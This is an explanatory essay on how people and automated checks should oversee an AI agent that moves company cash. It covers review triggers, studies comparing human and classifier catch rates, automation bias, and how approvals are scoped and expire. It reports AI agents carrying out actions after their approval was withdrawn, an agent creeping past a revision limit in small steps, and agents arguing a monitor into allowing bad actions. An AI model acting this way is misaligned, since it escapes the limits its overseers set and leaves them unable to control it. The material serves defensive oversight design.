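When a plan could harm others, such as a supplier, the company should add their losses to its own. But the test would still let it expose them to harm without their consent whenever checking cost more than the expected damage. Where the law requires human oversight, as it does for some lending systems, a company can't use the test to avoid it.

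The probabilities are often guesses. If staff have examined 600 similar plans and found no bad ones, they can be 95% confident only that the true share of bad plans is below about 0.5%. A reviewer who catches half the bad plans is well worth her cost if the share is 0.5%, but even a perfect reviewer would save only $75 per plan if it is 0.05%. The 600 good results are compatible with both shares, and the company would need about 6,000 to rule out a share above 0.05%. An unfamiliar state, by definition, has too few precedents for that.

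A trigger for human review may depend on predictions from the same model used to make the plan, so an error in the model can also keep the plan from being reviewed. For example, if the model omits tomorrow's payroll run, it won't predict the shortfall that a transfer today would cause. A trigger based on predicted loss would then treat the transfer as safe.

The company should therefore calculate the consequence triggers from facts outside the model, such as the amount, the type of account, the bank's current terms and the payment calendar. It should also have someone examine a random sample of the plans that set off no trigger, since otherwise it learns only about dangers it has already listed. Nakrani recommends such sampling after the fact even for his lowest-risk tier. A sample of 88 plans a year has a 59% chance of including at least one bad plan if 1% are bad, but only an 8% chance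 if 0.1% are, so it is likely to miss rare failures.

### How much should people review?

One position is that a person should review every consequential plan. The best argument for it is that review triggers cover only the dangers somebody foresaw. For example, a treasurer may know that the company will complete an acquisition on Thursday, but that fact isn't in any ledger and doesn't set off a trigger. Review also makes a named person answerable for each decision.

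Bankers have reasons to be cautious too. In The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*, Leong Yung Chee, chief financial officer of the Singaporean bank UOB, argues that accountability remains no matter what technology is used. He was discussing outside agents that act on customers' accounts. He expects banks to allow them eventually, within limits, so he isn't calling for a person to approve every payment.

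Automation can still save time when people make every decision. At the payments company Stripe, agents gather the material for compliance reviews and people make the final decisions. Priscilla Chong of Amazon Web Services, which supplies the platform, reports in The Business Times' *放慢脚步，加快速度* that this cut handling time by 26%. That figure comes from a supplier and doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

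A second approach is to concentrate review where the risk is highest. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues for this in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times. He would have people examine a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, but not an agent that assembles documents under tight permissions. He also wants banks to collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems, where they change an action and where they only add delay. Pan accepts that a checkpoint where reviewers rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit, provided the bank can explain which risk it controls.

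Pan supports his case with figures he attributes to McKinsey, which put human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent and the language model's usage fees at 20% to 25%. These figures are weak evidence about what a treasury should do. Pan doesn't name the McKinsey publication, which makes the method hard to check. The figures also leave out the losses that oversight prevented, and they describe an agent that handles many low-stakes conversations, whereas a treasury agent makes a few high-value transfers.

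Reviewing by risk depends on somebody rating the risk correctly, and the rating can go out of date. Pan recounts asking a senior leader at a global bank whether an agent's mandate could change as conditions changed. The leader called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

Others would let automated checks decide and leave only the exceptions to people. Charltons Quantum describes SAFR's checkpoint as a machine-speed version of the rule that two people must approve a payment, with the approval logic written in code. On this view, human sign-off can't remain the main control once agents act faster than people can intervene. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a company submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), credits the board's report with recognising that real-time human monitoring of agents doesn't scale. It also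 notes the report's point that some agent errors may be impossible to remedy, which makes a check before the action more important, whether a person or software performs it.

Automated checks can also be better than people at the same task. The treasurer might have approved the transfer that left Wednesday's payroll short, but a rule that reserves cash for the next 24 hours of scheduled payments would have stopped it. Code applies that rule identically at 03:00 and on the last afternoon before a holiday. But it can't apply a rule that nobody wrote, and someone who knows the rules can design a fraudulent payment that satisfies all of them.

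The treasury agent produces one plan an hour, and most plans can wait, so speed matters much less than it would for an agent that makes thousands of payments a minute. The better reason to automate its checks is that many of its dangers are simple to express in code. The company should use hard limits to prevent losses it couldn't survive and the scheduled-payments rule for everything in the calendar. The treasurer can then spend her time on large irreversible transfers, unfamiliar states and plans whose effects last beyond the forecast.

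## What reviewers are shown and how often they catch a bad plan

Review triggers send a plan to the treasurer, but she still has to notice what is wrong with it. Most people failed to do so in the largest recent test.

### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 people

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier built on a language model examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the study behind the change.

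A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands. The company published the totals and the two counts of disagreement, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

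| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's stayed flat.

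In a popular arrangement, software checks first and a person checks whatever passes. By the table's figures, requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. That 5% is six commands, too few to establish the difference firmly, but the result suggests that commands the software misses tend to be hard for people to catch too.

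At a catch rate of 13.6%, the invented $150 treasury review, which broke even at 20%, would cost more than it saved.

### How far the result carries over to a treasury

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It was making the classifier its default, and it reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had much less reason to read carefully than a treasurer who would have to explain a missed payroll.

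Other features of the study probably made the task easier than the treasurer's. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, while the treasury agent's transfer on Tuesday morning does not look dangerous. The 13.6% is good evidence that a review can fail badly, but a poor estimate of how often any particular treasurer would fail.

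The classifier's 89% needs similar caution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions the agent attempted in real sessions at the company. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history of the code.

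Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on. Transfers that can empty a payroll account belong in the same category. The advice relies on people reading more carefully when more is at stake, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

### Permission requests and plans in everyday use

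Claude Code can also ask users to approve a whole plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is encouraging for companies considering plan review over action review. People seem more inclined to engage with plans because they see them less often, and because each plan covers more and describes what the agent intends in ordinary language.

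However, a programmer may reject a sound plan because it is too ambitious, uses the wrong tool, or shows her that she asked for the wrong thing. The 39% doesn't separate those rejections from rejections of plans that would have done damage. Nobody swapped dangerous plans into these sessions, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6% for commands.

The 3% rejection rate could also make reviewers look less attentive than they are. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of inattention. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks off, and 62% of interactive users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

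Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the gap can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

### What people do with a whole plan

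The most direct evidence on plan review comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). In the study, 248 people recruited online used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The initial plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws. Those for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan were sound.

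The researchers varied two things. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant acted, and others had to accept it. Some could approve or correct each action as it came, and others could only watch. These are the shares of tasks that ended correctly:

| | Assistant acts alone | Person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stays as written | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

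None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The more interesting results lie in what people believed and what they changed.

For every plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Averaged across the published figures, participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the sound plans and the flawed ones. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Between 80% and 89% of these participants still trusted that plan. He et al. think this was because the plans were tidy, logically ordered and seemed to cover the request.

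The researchers' experts rated the written plan, not its result, so trust in a flawed plan was sometimes justified. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the assistant completed the task correctly in over 70% of cases without any edits. A reviewer who rejected every imperfect plan would have stopped many that worked.

Editing the currency plan raised success only slightly, from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the three tasks where the plan was already sound, editing lowered its average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, which led to more failures in the alarm task. If a treasurer can change the amount or timing of a transfer, the software should therefore rerun the forecast and the payment rules on the edited version before it moves any money.

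Checking individual actions gave steadier results. It helped most on the Japan trip, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate on that task was 3% to 6% when the assistant acted alone and 22% to 23% when people checked each action. Across all tasks, a third of the 717 attempts that started from a top-rated plan still failed. Approving a language agent's plan therefore doesn't cover mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. This matters less for the treasury agent, because its plan already states the exact amounts and accounts.

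Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident, and it didn't make their trust more accurate. The participants were handling imaginary money for a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result, so professionals might do better. A newer language model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would probably be harder to notice.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment on automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's output) in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when the correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

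Expertise reduces the bias without removing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

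| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers lost nearly half their accuracy on a task they could otherwise do well. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product that erred in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' confidence. But a treasury agent that is right for months could produce a stronger bias than ten correct mammogram suggestions did.

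In another medical experiment, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reviews that study, also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check independently. It adds that explanations of the AI system's reasoning don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

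Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, compared physicians who received some erroneous advice with physicians who received error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx gives figures that appear to come from this trial: accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the group that received some erroneous advice, despite training in the use of AI. Because these figures are secondhand, they deserve less weight than those from the other studies here.

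*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches the treasury's problem. Thirty-six programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the participants had been told that passing those checks didn't prove the code correct. Tuesday's treasury plan is in the same position, since it passes the agent's own test that no predicted balance falls below €100,000.

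The participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Beginner programmers succeeded in 17% of cases and advanced programmers in 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 79% of the cases they missed, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task where the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A near miss last month may therefore not keep a company's treasurer careful this month.

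### Why reading the forecast more carefully isn't enough

Reviewers in Anthropic's study would have caught most of the dangerous commands if they had paid more attention, because the danger was visible on the screen. Closer attention wouldn't help them if the forecast they were shown omitted the danger.

Suppose the treasury agent's search finds 100 plans that would cause a missed payment (the figures here are invented). The model predicts the shortfall in 80 of them, so the planner scores those low and drops them. It sends the other 20 to the treasurer because their forecasts look healthy. If she sees only the forecasts, she can read them carefully and still catch none of the 20. A reviewer who relies only on the model's predictions will share its errors, and the planner has already dropped the plans whose predictions would have warned her.

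Better presentation of the same information can even make review worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for reviewing a web-browsing agent's work. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the evidence. It gave a requirement a green tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even where that record was wrong.

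Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They were about as accurate with the new interface (37 of 48 cases) as with the plain one (35 of 48). They found errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the plain one.

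The remedy has to bring in something that doesn't come from the same model. There are three main candidates:

| Remedy | What it can reveal in the treasury | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | Payments on the calendar, the bank's current notice period, live balances | Events that nobody has recorded |
| A second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Anything absent from the data both models learned from |
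| A domain simulator | Breaches of known rules, at any distance ahead | Customers' behaviour, and rules that have changed since someone wrote the code |

Independent data is usually the easiest to get and should come first. The payment calendar lists Wednesday's payroll run no matter how far ahead the agent looks. The treasurer is another source when she knows something that isn't in any ledger.

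A second model helps more when its mistakes differ from the first model's. If each model misses 10% of dangerous plans and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% of them. If the second model misses half of the plans the first one misses, both miss 5%. Two models fitted to the same company ledger are likely to be closer to the second case, since neither was trained on an example of a missed payroll.

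The second check also shouldn't depend on the agent's own account of its plan. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. When the company tried including those messages and the agent's tool results, the classifier did worse on real dangerous actions.

A domain simulator is a program that people write from known rules. A robotics company needs a physics engine, but the treasury's version could be a few pages of code that apply settlement times, notice periods and scheduled payments to the current balances. It can run 24 hours ahead with no compounding error in the scheduled items. It can't predict which customers will pay late, so the treasury would still need the learned model. Someone also has to update the simulator when the bank changes its terms.

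### Simulating a purchase before making it

A check with a learned model can still be useful when no simulator exists. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. Checking out ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. The researchers trained a language model on recorded shopping sessions to predict the site's next response. Before checking out, the agent used this transition model to predict the outcome. It checked out only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping, up to a maximum number of checks.

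All seven agents bought the right product more often with the check than without it. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 15.6 percentage points. These are the success rates of four of them:

| Agent | No check | Up to 2 checks | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

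Many of the gains are small enough that chance could explain them, but improvement in every case makes a real effect likely. More checks didn't always help. The researchers attribute this to repeated checking changing the agent's later behaviour and taking it into situations where the model is less reliable. Repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to hit on a bad purchase that the model wrongly approves. The researchers recommend between 2 and 10 checks.

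The best success rate in the experiment was 65%, so more than a third of the tasks failed even then. Success rates also don't show how many bad purchases the check stopped or how many good ones it held up, and a treasury would need both numbers. A check like this seems worthwhile as a screen before human review, but it would be far too weak as the only safeguard on an irreversible payment.

The same researchers found a large benefit from starting simulated sessions with real data. They had agents work inside the transition model, replayed their actions on the real shopping site, and compared the success rate with that of agents that had worked directly on the site. With GPT-4o as the agent, the replayed actions succeeded 56% as often. When the simulated session started from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 100%. For the treasury, the equivalent is to load the live balances and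 the bank's current terms before every forecast.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes simulation-in-the-loop, in which agents show people several simulated futures before they commit to an action. In the paper's example, a travel agent program suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. A traveller who sees only that suggestion may well approve it. With simulation, she also sees that the short connection has a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids that risk for $50 more, and that she could fly to another airport.

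A designer has three choices to make:

- **Lookahead depth** is how far ahead the simulated futures go. Deeper ones reveal more but contain more compounding error.
- **Breadth** is how many futures the person sees. One is easy to read but hides the alternatives, and many are tiring to compare.
- **Detail** is how finely each future is worked out. Coarse versions are quick but can omit the fact that matters.

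This is a perspective paper, and He and Lim haven't tested the idea on users. They acknowledge that language models may invent futures or make them too optimistic, and that comparing several futures takes effort. The futures would also inherit errors from the forecasts behind them. If the treasury agent showed four futures from its six-hour forecasts, all four would end before payday.

The idea works better if the page isn't limited to what the model can predict. For the treasury, a sensible depth for the display is the consequence horizon of 24 hours, with forecasts for the first six and known facts for the rest. The reviewer then needs five kinds of information:

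1. **Predicted consequences**, as balances in each account and not as the agent's overall score.
2. **Alternatives**, always including no transfer at all. Ordinary code should select them by a fixed rule, because a planner's own runners-up are often slight variations on its favourite.
3. **Uncertainty at each step**, taken from measured errors, so that hour 6 doesn't look as solid as hour 1.
4. **The point where the rollout ends**, with a visible gap after it. A chart that simply stops at 15:00 invites the reader to assume that nothing happens later.
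5. **What staff can't undo**, and the earliest time at which they could get the money back.

Some evidence supports organising the page around results rather than the agent's steps. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people reviewed answers with three types of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when it listed requirements and assumptions. The tasks weren't evenly balanced between the summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. They also asked to see alternatives and what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

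The order of information on the page also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system wears down the skills that oversight needs. It describes designs that let people choose whether and when to see an AI system's output, which preserves their ability to work without it. A treasurer who thinks about the next 24 hours before she opens the forecast regularly practices noticing what it leaves out.

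### A review sheet for Tuesday's transfer

Here is a one-page sheet for the plan that would have left Wednesday's payroll short. All the figures are invented, as before. The software fills in every line except 5 and 11, and it keeps lines 6 to 10 hidden until the treasurer has completed line 5.

| Line | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed action | Move €400,000 from payroll to deposit at 09:00 Tuesday, then no transfers until the afternoon | Agent's plan |
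| 2. Can staff undo it? | No. The money can return at 09:00 Wednesday at the earliest | Bank's current terms |
| 3. Scheduled payments before then | Payroll run, €550,000, 05:00 Wednesday | Payment calendar |
| 4. Balances after those payments | Payroll: **€350,000 short**. Operating: €200,000 | Live balances and calendar |
| 5. What isn't on the calendar? | The treasurer lists any deal, dispute, late customer or change of terms she knows about | Treasurer |
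| 6. Forecast for the payroll account | €200,000 at every hour. Possible error: €3,000 at 10:00, €9,000 at 12:00, €18,000 at 15:00 | Transition model and measured errors |
| 7. Forecast ends | 15:00 Tuesday, 18 hours before the money can return | Planner's log |
| 8. Alternatives | No transfer: payroll account falls to €50,000 on Wednesday. Move €50,000 from operating to payroll: no account falls below €100,000 | Live balances and calendar |
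| 9. Expected gain | About €8 over six hours | Transition model |
| 10. Triggers | Irreversible transfer; effects beyond the depth cap | Review rules |
| 11. Decision | Approve, reject or return, with a reason, name and time. Approval lapses at 10:00 | Treasurer |

Lines 2 to 4 show the problem without using the transition model. Line 8 also shows that doing nothing would leave the payroll account below the company's €100,000 minimum, which the agent's forecast couldn't show. The sheet has no space for the agent's explanation of its plan. If the treasurer wants to know why the agent keeps proposing such transfers, she can ask for an explanation after she has decided.

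The scheduled-payments rule would have blocked this transfer without human review. The treasurer's review is worth her time on plans that look fine on line 4 but fail because of something on line 5. If she leaves line 5 blank on every sheet for months, she may have nothing to add to these reviews, or she may have stopped thinking about the question.

### Measuring her catch rate

The company can find out which by using Anthropic's method. Every so often, it puts a sheet for a bad plan into the treasurer's queue, and software blocks the transfer even if she approves it. The flaws should vary, because if every one showed up as a negative number on line 4, the test would measure only whether she notices a negative number there. One sheet might have a supplier's payment missing from the calendar, and another might rely on a notice period that a recent letter from the bank has changed.

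A small company will be slow to learn how often its reviewer catches bad plans. If she catches 20 of 40 planted bad plans, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a useful review from one that catches 13.6% of bad plans, the rate in Anthropic's study, but not to detect a gradual decline.

The treasurer should see her results. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants learned after three tasks how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Some of that improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence didn't become more accurate, so asking the treasurer how sure she is would be a poor substitute for testing her with planted plans.

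The time the treasurer takes is somewhat more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. A long review can still be a poor one, because the treasurer may have spent all of it on the forecast.

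## How much an agent may do on one approval

When the treasurer signs a review sheet, the company also has to know what her signature allows. It could allow a single transfer in the next few minutes, or anything the agent decides to do for the rest of the day. Payment software can enforce the narrower limit only if somebody has written it down.

### What an approval covers

An approval should name a fixed version of the plan, the accounts or systems the agent may use, limits on amount and time, and an execution length. Take the invented company that keeps its accounts in dollars, with its 8-hour depth cap, its 12-hour wait for deposit withdrawals and its $200,000 buffer. At 09:00 the agent proposes an 8-hour plan, and the treasurer approves the first four steps:

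| Term | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Plan version | Plan 14, which model version 3 made from the 09:00 balances |
| Accounts | From operating to payroll and deposit, and no others |
| Amounts | $60,000 to payroll at 09:00, $350,000 to deposit at 12:00 |
| Time | Until 13:00 |
| Execution length | 4 of the plan's 8 hourly steps |

The plan also contains a $100,000 transfer to payroll at 15:00. Her approval doesn't cover it, so the agent will have to ask again.

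Verifying who gave an approval does not establish what it covers. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who confirms a machinery order with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The scan still matches, but she never agreed to the revised order. Tsipursky proposes tying the approval to the transaction on her screen and recording which version she saw.

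*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the user gave it. One product displayed a command without some of its arguments, so the user approved less than the product ran. In the other five cases, the product kept using an approval after something had changed, such as a script being rewritten. Advisories include only known failures, so they can't give a failure rate, but these suggest that a badly defined scope deserves as much attention as an approval that expires too late.

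### Looking far and acting briefly

Execution length should usually be shorter than rollout depth, because later actions in a plan have less forecast after them. In a rollout of depth K, K predicted states follow the first action, K − 1 follow the second, and K − m + 1 follow the mth. If an action's effects can take h steps to appear, the forecast covers all m actions only when

m ≤ K − h + 1.

A transfer into the deposit account has a consequence horizon of 12 hours. A rollout depth of 12 would let the agent carry out one step before planning again, but the company's actual depth is 8. No execution length meets the condition at that depth, so the treasurer still has to check the payment calendar for the noon deposit.

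A transfer between the operating and payroll accounts has a consequence horizon of one hour, because staff can reverse it in that time. The condition would allow all eight steps, but eight would be a poor choice because the last action would depend on balances the agent observed seven hours earlier. In the company's replays, the 95th-percentile error grew from $20,000 at one hour to $180,000 at eight. Observing the balances again returns the error to its one-hour level.

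In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) used this approach to control fans and water valves in a large data centre. They fitted a transition model to three hours of cautious experimentation. Their planner had an execution length of one and replanned every 30 seconds. Its forecasts assumed that server load and the temperature of the incoming water would stay constant. That assumption would be dangerous if the controller carried out the whole trajectory, but frequent replanning let it react when either changed. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a planner for simulated control tasks that, in its main configuration, also executes one block of actions before replanning.

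Some robot systems vary how many steps they execute before replanning. *What Makes a VLA Reactive* (2026) describes a method that acts for longer when its predicted actions are certain and replans sooner when they aren't. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue against using any fixed number of steps, because a plan's reliability changes from one stage of a task to the next. Their robots replan when a monitor detects that the current actions have stopped advancing the task.

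A company can safely let its agent stop early in this way. It shouldn't let the agent decide to run past the approved length, because the agent would then run longest without supervision when its model is confidently wrong.

### How replanning can replace an approved plan

Frequent replanning keeps the agent's information fresh, but it also produces a new plan every hour. Suppose the software lets the agent revise an approved plan as long as no revision changes an amount by more than 10%. The agent raises the $350,000 deposit by 10% at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. It then transfers about $466,000, a third more than the treasurer approved, without breaking the rule. The software should have compared each revision with the version she approved, not with the previous revision.

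There are three ways to prevent this:

| What she approves | What the agent can change without asking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | Nothing | The agent can't use new information without another request |
| An envelope of permitted actions | Anything within the limits | She has to judge the worst plan the envelope allows |
| A plan, with fresh approval after a material change | Minor details | Somebody has to define "material" |

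An envelope might let the agent move up to $100,000 at a time between the operating and payroll accounts, and $250,000 in total, until 17:00. The treasurer would have to consider what happens if all $250,000 leaves the operating account just before a large supplier payment. The agent's current plan is a poor guide to that risk, because the agent is free to abandon it. The total should count every transfer in either direction, or the agent could move the same money back and forth all day.

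Separate agents' envelopes can also combine to allow more than a task permits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task that permits one purchase. If each of two agents has its own allowance, together they can buy two items. A shared reservation prevents this, and two treasury agents would likewise need to draw on one company-wide limit. The paper also suggests letting an agent explore within narrow permissions and request any expansion separately. In a treasury, the agent could read balances and run forecasts freely but would need a new approval to use another account.

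Exact approval suits deposit transfers, because they are rare and nobody can reverse them in time. An envelope suits small transfers between operating and payroll. The third method is useful for a plan that mixes the two, if the company defines material changes narrowly. Any new account, recipient or irreversible step should count as material, however small. A reduction in a payroll transfer should also count, because moving too little money to payroll can do as much harm as moving too much to deposit.

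### When an approval lapses

An approval depends on facts that can change after the treasurer signs, so the company needs rules for when it ends. It should lapse when:

- an observed balance falls outside the range the plan predicted;
- a term changes, such as the bank's notice period, a payment date or a recipient's details;
- its time limit expires;
- the company installs a new version of the transition model or changes the planner's settings.

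The first rule has a parallel in planners that start again when their current trajectory becomes too unlikely or their predictions too uncertain (*Spatial Attention*, 2026). Those planners replace the plan themselves, while the treasury agent would have to return to a person.

The right time limit depends on how quickly the situation changes. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when checked were no longer acceptable eight steps later. The researchers then gave each approval its own lifetime:

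lifetime = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent average change per step.

An account that is $240,000 above the buffer and has lately moved by $60,000 an hour would get four hours. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the rule did not reduce the average reward, while a fixed deadline lowered it from −960 to −1,200. The researchers compared rewards only on that system. They also call the rule a heuristic, because one abrupt change can be faster than the average. A treasury should subtract scheduled payments from the amount above the buffer before applying the rule, and should also keep a fixed maximum.

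Shraga and colleagues measure an approval's age from the time of the observation it relies on. If the treasurer signs at 09:40 using the 09:00 balances, a one-hour approval ends at 10:00. Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action, which would suit a single deposit but rule out a four-hour approval.

A new model version needs a rule even though it doesn't change the transfers on the sheet, because the company measured the predicted range with the old model. The new model may also choose quite different transfers within an envelope. Engineers can avoid most interruptions by installing new versions between approvals.

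### Who checks that an approval is still valid

The agent can't be the one to enforce these rules. Santos-Grueiro gave agents 18 tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval, or changed a condition it depended on, while the agent was working. The instructions allowed an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. These are the runs that ended with an unauthorised action:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
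|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some runs. Without a signal, the agents could not detect many of the changes, so the first column partly reflects bad luck. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36, and the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those. A prompt notice helped every model. Being able to look up the status helped much less, mainly because most models seldom did so.

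The payment software should therefore check the approval itself, in the same operation as the transfer. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a check shortly before the action missed cases where somebody withdrew approval between the check and the action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller that gives each validated plan a single-use identifier. Submitting the plan uses up the identifier, even if the plan then fails. The controller also rejects the plan if the relevant resources or permissions have changed since validation.

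A check can also be too strict. All five of Santos-Grueiro's models grouped two changes that a person had approved for the same version of a record. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the approval for the second. If the treasury tied its approval to the exact 09:00 balances, the $60,000 transfer to payroll would cancel the approval for the deposit. The software should instead compare each balance with the plan's forecast, which includes the effects of the plan's transfers.

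### A missing payment at noon

The treasurer's approval from 09:00 is still in force when the agent reads the balances at 12:00, three hours into the 8-hour plan. The forecast for the operating account is $840,000, with a measured error of $50,000 at three hours, so the predicted range is $790,000 to $890,000. But the account holds $700,000, because a customer hasn't paid $140,000 that was due that morning. All these figures are invented.

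| Operating account | Forecast | If the plan continues without the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $840,000 | $700,000 |
| 13:00, after $350,000 to deposit | $490,000 | $350,000 |
| 16:00, after $100,000 to payroll | $390,000 | $250,000 |
| 17:00, after $150,000 to suppliers | $240,000 | $100,000 |

The deposit would leave the account $100,000 below its buffer by 17:00, and the money couldn't be returned until midnight. The approval lapses at 12:00, so the payment software blocks the deposit.

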